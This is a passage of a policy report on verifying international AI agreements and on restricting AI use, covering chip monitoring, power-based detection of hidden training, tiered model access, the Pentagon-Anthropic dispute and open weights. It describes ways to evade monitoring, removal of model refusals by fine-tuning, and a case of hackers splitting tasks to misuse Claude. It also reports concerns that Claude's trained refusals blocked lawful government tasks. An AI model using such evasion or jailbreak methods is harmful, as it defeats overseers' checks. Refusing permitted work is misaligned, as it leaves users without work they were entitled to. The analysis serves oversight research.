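The necessary preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders", may take too long. Ansari cites an estimate that building monitoring functions into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years. If efficiency tripled each year, the same capability would need less than 1/400 of the original compute after even the shorter schedule of five and a half years. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips by hand much sooner if governments let them into the data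 centers.

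## Verifying how AI chips are used

After inspectors count the chips in a data center, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. How much they need to learn depends on the rule. A fairly modest rule might require states to declare any training run of 10^26 operations or more but let them run finished models without limit. Suppose a government declares a data center with 100,000 chips, 40,000 of them training a new model and the other 60,000 running finished models to answer customers' questions.

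Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four questions, which in this case would be:

1. Did the 40,000 chips carry out the training that the developer declared?
2. Does the new model meet any conditions in the agreement, such as passing a safety test?
3. Are the other 60,000 chips doing any large-scale training?
4. Does the government have other large clusters that it has not declared?

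The rule in this example sets no conditions on the model itself, so inspectors could skip the safety test. They would still have to check that the declaration is correct and complete, as the IAEA does with uranium. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so doing the other checks well does not make up for it.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", or ways of answering these questions. Each could in principle be enough on its own, and a treaty could use several in case one fails.

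| Layer | What it would show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed record of the code and data that each chip ran | Chips whose owners cannot falsify the record |
| Taps on the network | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Trusted taps, software to analyze the data and, for the strongest versions, redesigned network hardware |
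| Sensors, plus re-running some of the work | Whether the declared training really happened, and whether the chips had time and power left for anything else | Sensors, tamper-proof cases, secure computers and good predictions of power use |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about and report | Little new technology, but a safe way to reach inspectors |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Little new technology, but nobody knows how well staff could lie |
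| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Evidence that other countries can check |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the most complete information about how the chips are used. A chip would start only with system software that the inspectors had approved. That software would log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. The log would be reliable only if the chip were secure, and outsiders have repeatedly broken comparable features made by large companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

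Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine them and attach them to chips already in use. The layer that relies on sensors would work roughly like this:

1. The developer declares its code, its training data and a series of saved versions of the model.
2. On a small secure cluster, inspectors re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved versions.
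3. They calculate how much time and power the declared work should have needed.
4. They compare the answer with the sensor readings. If the chips drew too much power or seemed oddly slow, they may also have been doing something else.

The developer would be handing over its most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected country guard the room and control what information leaves it. The inspectors would supply and run the machines inside.

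The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. But a government could restrict the project to a small, loyal group, and AI systems that take over engineering work will reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

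Sensors don't help if inspectors don't know a data center exists. To find it, they would have to track chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart proposed, or rely on informants and spies.

Most of the redundancy is still theoretical. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

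A cruder method, workload classification, may be enough for the rule in this example. Inspectors would infer what kind of task a chip is running from signals such as its power draw. Baker and colleagues rank this method only as a supplement to the six layers, because it cannot show what sort of model a developer is training. But they also note that a rule about training alone is easier to check. Inspectors would need to establish only that the 60,000 chips are not training.

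### Telling training from inference

In April 2026, Ansari could find no published measurements of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several experiments have since provided some.

The method relies on a physical difference between training a model and running it. When a model runs, data passes forward through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as only processing it.

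Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to large data-center chips, and used them to build a classifier that distinguishes AI training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work. It also did well on each type of chip when built using data from only the other eight.

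The counters don't reveal the model's weights or training data, which makes them fairly easy for a company to accept. But the owner of a chip controls the software that reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if somebody builds tamper-resistant counters and a secure way to send the readings.

A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 data-center chip. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 AI models, each during training and inference, and 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models absent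 from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the point in each training step when the chip changes the model's weights. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws less power.

The result comes from one chip and from models much smaller than the leading ones. The inference recordings covered only models processing prompts, not generating answers. A later test suggests that such details matter. Another researcher, Tom Kimpson, applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings, and one version labeled every sample of a model processing prompts as training.

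*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which inspectors record the GPU's supply current during declared work and then flag anything different, so they need no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. On the test day he ran bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in the middle of ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

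Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time, though, and less than half an hour was inference. A test that short cannot rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour when the chip is busy. Inspectors also have to witness the reference recordings, because a monitor based on corrupted recordings can miss training without raising an alarm. They should spread the recordings over several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single day as the reference, the check flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

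An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. The alarm went off almost continuously during harmless, undeclared non-AI work. This makes the monitor hard to combine with a rule that leaves inference unrestricted, because the operator would have to declare every kind of work in advance and let inspectors record it. A company that runs one model might accept this, but a cloud provider with thousands of customers would find it much harder.

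Monitoring a whole building's power use from outside would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A meter on the building's power supply could detect it with as few as two readings a second. In their simulations, this method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. However, they had no measurements from a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

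Disguising training made it harder to detect in some of these experiments, but also slowed it, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

### What a 1 percent error rate means

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate will produce many false alarms when inspectors use it on many chips. If the rate is 1 percent and a data center has 100,000 chips, all used within the rules, each check will flag about 1,000 of them. Repeating the check every five minutes will produce about 288,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, applied to each chip, would produce more than 11,000 an hour across the same data center.

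An alarm by itself is therefore weak evidence of secret training. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 chips are being used for secret training and the detector flags 96 of them. It will also flag 999 of the other 99,900 chips, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

Inspectors can make alarms more reliable by combining results. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to an average of 0.1, while still catching 88 percent of the chips that were training. But errors are not independent, because a chip doing an unusual but legal job will probably set off the alarm each time. Comparing results across chips may help more, because a training run near the threshold needs thousands of chips working in sync. A few scattered alarms are therefore probably mistakes, but thousands at once in the same building would justify a visit.

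In the simulations of data-center power, combining a day of checks cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run. The method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that were hardest to detect. If inspectors applied it to 100 data centers every day, they would get about 36 false alarms a year.

Somebody would have to investigate each alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation and, if necessary, inspecting the suspicious site more closely. Inspectors could then ask to see information that is normally confidential. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

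### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Classifiers estimate what kind of work a chip is doing. If a rule sets a threshold for the amount of work, inspectors also want to know how much the chip has done. Every operation uses energy, so they might try to infer the total from an electricity meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that metering electricity use alone reveals little about hidden work, because the energy needed for one operation varies with conditions that an outside meter cannot detect. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. If it used 80 and the meter shows 100, the other 20 could have powered hidden work, and inspectors would have no grounds to object.

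They measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the largest amount of hidden work as a share of what the machine could do in total:

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they cannot rule out | Time for 100,000 chips to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter only, worst case | 116% | 25 days |
| A power meter, plus the ability to re-run declared work under the tightest conditions | 5.9% | 16 months |

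The times assume, as in the earlier example, that each chip can do 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The first share can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of operation faster than others. That share is also deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that every unknown favors the cheat at once. But the researchers found an arrangement that would hide at least 41 percent, enough to reach the threshold in about 10 weeks.

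Power meters are therefore much more useful combined with re-running the declared work, as Baker and colleagues proposed, than on their own. Even the best result leaves a gap equal to 5,900 chips, which becomes more dangerous as training gets more efficient.

### Why rules on research are harder to check

Better methods make a compute threshold less effective, so some proposed treaties would also restrict the research that produces them. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but much research needs far less computing power.

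*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the example, and eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

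Besides the problem of size, an inspector has to read and understand a piece of research to judge whether it breaks the rule, whereas they can count operations without understanding them. The result may also be an idea that a researcher can memorize and take elsewhere. Scher does not say which research a treaty should ban, and deciding that could cause as many disputes as the list of forbidden bomb research in the Iran deal.

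Inspectors have some advantages. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need bigger experiments, which are easier to notice. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people able to contribute to leading models. Most would probably obey a law. He guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

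Scher lists 28 measures that might help, many of them borrowed from other fields:

- Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Whistleblowers could earn rewards. An American program for financial fraud pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- An AI system could read a company's code and report only what appears to break the rules.
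- Inspectors could test new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain.

These measures would work best against companies that inspectors already know about. A secret government laboratory would not let auditors in, so finding one would depend mainly on informants and spies. Automation makes the search harder, because a government can copy an AI system that does research and run it in secret. But inspectors could monitor every step an AI system takes without the legal objections that monitoring a person would raise.

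The measures are also far more intrusive than a power meter. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and he accepts that some of his ideas may prove undesirable. A government could reasonably refuse to have its scientists monitored this closely, even if it would let inspectors count its chips.

### Who decides when checking is good enough

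In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer banned all tests except underground ones, the only kind that required inspectors.

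Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. He expects the same dispute over AI. Experiments can show that a detector catches 87 percent of hidden runs in a day, but not whether that is enough.

Daley considers an agreement much like the one in the example, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance so that neither takes the other by surprise. He argues that familiar problems of verification would feed one another in a loop:

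1. Monitoring can give away secrets (the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described), so each country restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, more doubt remains about whether the other side is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which strengthens the original fear of spying.

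Better technology does not necessarily make verification less intrusive. Software that can detect a forbidden training run might also reveal, from the same records, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government handing over data today also has to consider what a rival's future systems could be used to extract from it.

There is good evidence for this concern. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from the way a model routed it internally.

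Daley's main remedy is a property he calls filterability. A monitoring system should let inspectors confirm compliance without collecting other useful information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The 2026 experiments suggest that inspectors could do without most of the detail. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 of their readings, accuracy fell from 97 to 95 percent, and the meter for a whole building needs only a few readings a second. But nobody has yet shown that a hostile government could do no harm with the remaining data, and no filter can limit what that government's spies learn elsewhere.

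He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under assumptions both sides have agreed on in advance. They would publish how uncertain the results are but keep the methods secret. This is meant to stop opponents from treating every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement cannot work. During the test-ban debates, for example, critics stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction. Expert tests would help only if both governments trusted the experts, and that trust can't be assumed between the United States and China.

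Warnings also need to arrive before a developer has trained and copied a model. Daley therefore favors monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed 29 days to reach the threshold, so a daily check could leave other governments several weeks to respond, but a dispute like those that followed inspections in Iran would use up all of that time.

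He expects these remedies to slow the cycle but not end it, and they depend on both countries wanting an agreement. A government that believes a small lead in AI will become permanent has little reason to warn its rivals.

Governments could start testing verification methods before they agree on anything else. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used many of its ideas, but its work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. A few such exercises have begun. The engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment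 for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

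## Restricting what AI models may be used for

Even without a treaty, companies and governments already restrict how people use AI models and chips. These restrictions are like those on the use of uranium and chlorine. How well each one works depends on who can detect a breach and who can stop it.

| Rule | Who sets it | Who can see a breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy for a model on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer, by blocking requests or closing the account |
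| Different safeguards for different users | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contract for a model on the customer's own secure network | Developer and customer | Customer | Customer, or the developer through training before delivery |
| License for downloadable weights | Developer | Usually only the user | Nobody directly, though the developer can sue |
| End-use condition on exported chips | Exporting government | Buyer, and visiting officials to some extent | Exporting government, by refusing later sales |

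### Models on the developer's own servers

Most people use the leading models over the internet. The weights stay in a data center that the developer owns or rents, and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. The developer's usage policy lists forbidden purposes, such as making weapons or stealing data, and the developer can enforce it in several ways:

1. It trains the model to refuse certain requests.
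2. Separate software screens requests and answers as they pass through, and can block them.
3. Staff look for suspicious patterns in the records and close accounts.

An AI developer can read each request before answering it, which gives it a closer view of its customers than any uranium supplier has.

An AI company cannot always tell what a request is for by reading it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were testing a client's defenses. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

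Watching for such patterns means keeping records of what customers ask. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, for safety purposes. The trade-off between transparency and security arises again here, between a developer and its customers. A law firm or a drug company may not want a supplier to hold its confidential work for a month, but a developer that kept nothing would find it much harder to spot a scheme spread over several weeks.

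### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company testing its own network for weaknesses and a criminal planning to break into it may send an AI model the same request. If the developer looks only at the text, it has to answer both or refuse both. If it also knows who is asking, it has a better chance of answering only the company.

Anthropic uses this approach for its two most capable models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the company said that they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

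The first such pair came out in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to only a handful of organizations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that it released a public version less than three months later. *Behold Mythos!* calls the limits on Fable 5's users unprecedented. If a request touched on a sensitive area, such as distillation (using one model's answers to train another), an older model could answer instead, and the user was supposed to be told.

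These safeguards block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that a later change to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false positives, so the original version must have blocked many harmless requests. Vetting also favors large, established institutions. A small laboratory with a good reason to study a dangerous virus may find it harder to prove that it is trustworthy.

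Tiered access resembles export licensing, except that a private company decides who counts as a legitimate user. Rejected applicants may have no right of appeal. Approval establishes only who the customer is, so the developer still has to watch for a customer's employee who misuses the model or a thief who steals a password.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some customers will not let a supplier see their work. The US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. Judge Rita Lin described how it worked in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see the department's requests, and could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. Monitoring software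 scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores, so the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit".

That policy allowed the department to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

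On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department's lawyers later took the narrower position in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

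The department argued that the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. It feared that during an operation Claude might refuse an order or Anthropic might interfere with the model. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for those who depend on it.

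Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It told the department that it had no objection to the operation, and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about surveillance, because a developer knows a good deal about how its own model fails. Whether surveillance law is adequate is a political question, and the department's objection to a private veto is stronger there. But allowing "all lawful uses" offers little protection where Congress has not yet passed a law.

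### Two rulings on the same dispute

The department had made separate designations under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here". The judge accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly.

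On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

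Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the first law requires a bad motive and the second, as the majority read it, does not. Under the majority's reading, it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the second law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

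The judges also disagreed about what a developer can enforce. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic can train restrictions into a model before delivery, and that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version.

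Both descriptions can be true. Once the customer has the model, the developer can no longer monitor its use or intervene, but any refusals trained into the model remain. Testing should reveal whether the model refuses routine work, but it could miss refusals that happen only in unusual situations, the kind a commander would worry about most.

The appeals court's ruling lets the department keep excluding Claude for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects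 the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which carried his remarks, also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

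Few customers could fight back as the Pentagon did. If a developer changes its terms or closes an account, a small company can only look for another supplier, and it may have built its business around the first one. Uranium suppliers have similar power over a country that depends on their fuel, but its government can negotiate the conditions of sale.

### Weights that anyone can download

A customer who wants to escape this dependence can choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer may attach a license that forbids certain uses, but it gives up nearly every means of enforcing it:

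1. The user runs the model on other chips, so the requests never reach the developer.
2. The user can leave out any screening software, because it is a separate program.
3. More training can remove the model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.
4. If the developer discovers misuse, it cannot recall the copies.

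A reactor supplier keeps some leverage after the sale because the buyer will need fuel and spare parts. A downloaded model needs neither.

Meta's license for Llama 2 prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had nonetheless used an earlier Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it had no way to switch the model off. It could in theory have sued, but it would have had to identify the users and find a court whose rulings they would follow. That same month Meta gave American defense agencies and their contractors permission to use its models, so the ban then mostly restrained other users who chose to comply with the license.

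Some developers do not restrict use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, a standard software license that allows use for any purpose. Many programmers prefer such licenses on principle, and the usual definition of open-source software excludes licenses that forbid use in particular fields.

The main benefits of open models come from the same loss of control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study the weights and adapt the model to a language or task that large companies neglect. No supplier can change the terms or withdraw the model, which matters to governments that have seen other countries lose access to a technology.

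These benefits have persuaded some American companies to use even Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that the companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs found that the models were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. They still called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

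The government can enforce a rule of this kind because it can audit its contractors and stop paying them. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe federal restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign that supply chain powers are becoming more important in AI. Such rules protect American systems from a foreign model, but they don't stop a criminal from using it. An American open model would create the same difficulty.

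Supporters of open models reply that the danger depends on what a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. A US Commerce Department agency accepted much of this argument in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is a weaker defense of publishing a model with abilities that Anthropic now reserves for vetted users, because the developer could not limit those abilities to cybersecurity firms and biomedical laboratories once the weights were public. After such a model is published, no one can reliably control its use, even with a license.

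### Chips sold on conditions

Governments can also try to limit how AI is used by controlling chip sales. End-use rules in American export law can require a license for a sale when the seller knows that the buyer has a forbidden purpose. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that sellers could need a license to supply chips or rented computing power if they knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers have little reason to look hard for such plans, which buyers have strong reason to hide.

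In January 2026 the department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Its conditions included safeguards against military use and checks on customers who would use the chips remotely. American officials can ask to visit a buyer, but in China they need the government's cooperation. On a visit they may be able to confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, but they cannot tell what the chips have computed unless the chips also carry monitoring that researchers are still developing.

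Most chip controls therefore depend on who gets the chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided the world into tiers, with different limits on sales to each, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists possible replacements, including worldwide licensing without tiers and tighter controls on places where smuggling is common. These would restrict who could buy chips more than how buyers could use them.

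### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government applied the same approach to finished models on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An internet service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. It restored access on July 1.

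Fable 5 already had safeguards that limited its use for hacking and biology. The government overrode them with a control on access, which was much easier to enforce because officials only had to deal with one company and its servers. But the control stopped harmless work as well as dangerous work. Nobody could have withdrawn a downloadable model this way.

The legal basis for such decisions is unclear. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security pointed out that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration would have needed statutory authority to impose it. Later in June, though, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners under pressure from the administration. PYMNTS reported that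 Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is hard to judge while the text is secret, but the June withdrawal gave every developer a reason to cooperate. Publishing the standard would at least let developers know in advance what would get a model withdrawn, and let a court decide whether the government had applied the standard fairly.

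Cutting off access also works only while customers have no alternative. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 for those 19 days could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. It would probably have been less capable, but neither government could have monitored how the customer used it.
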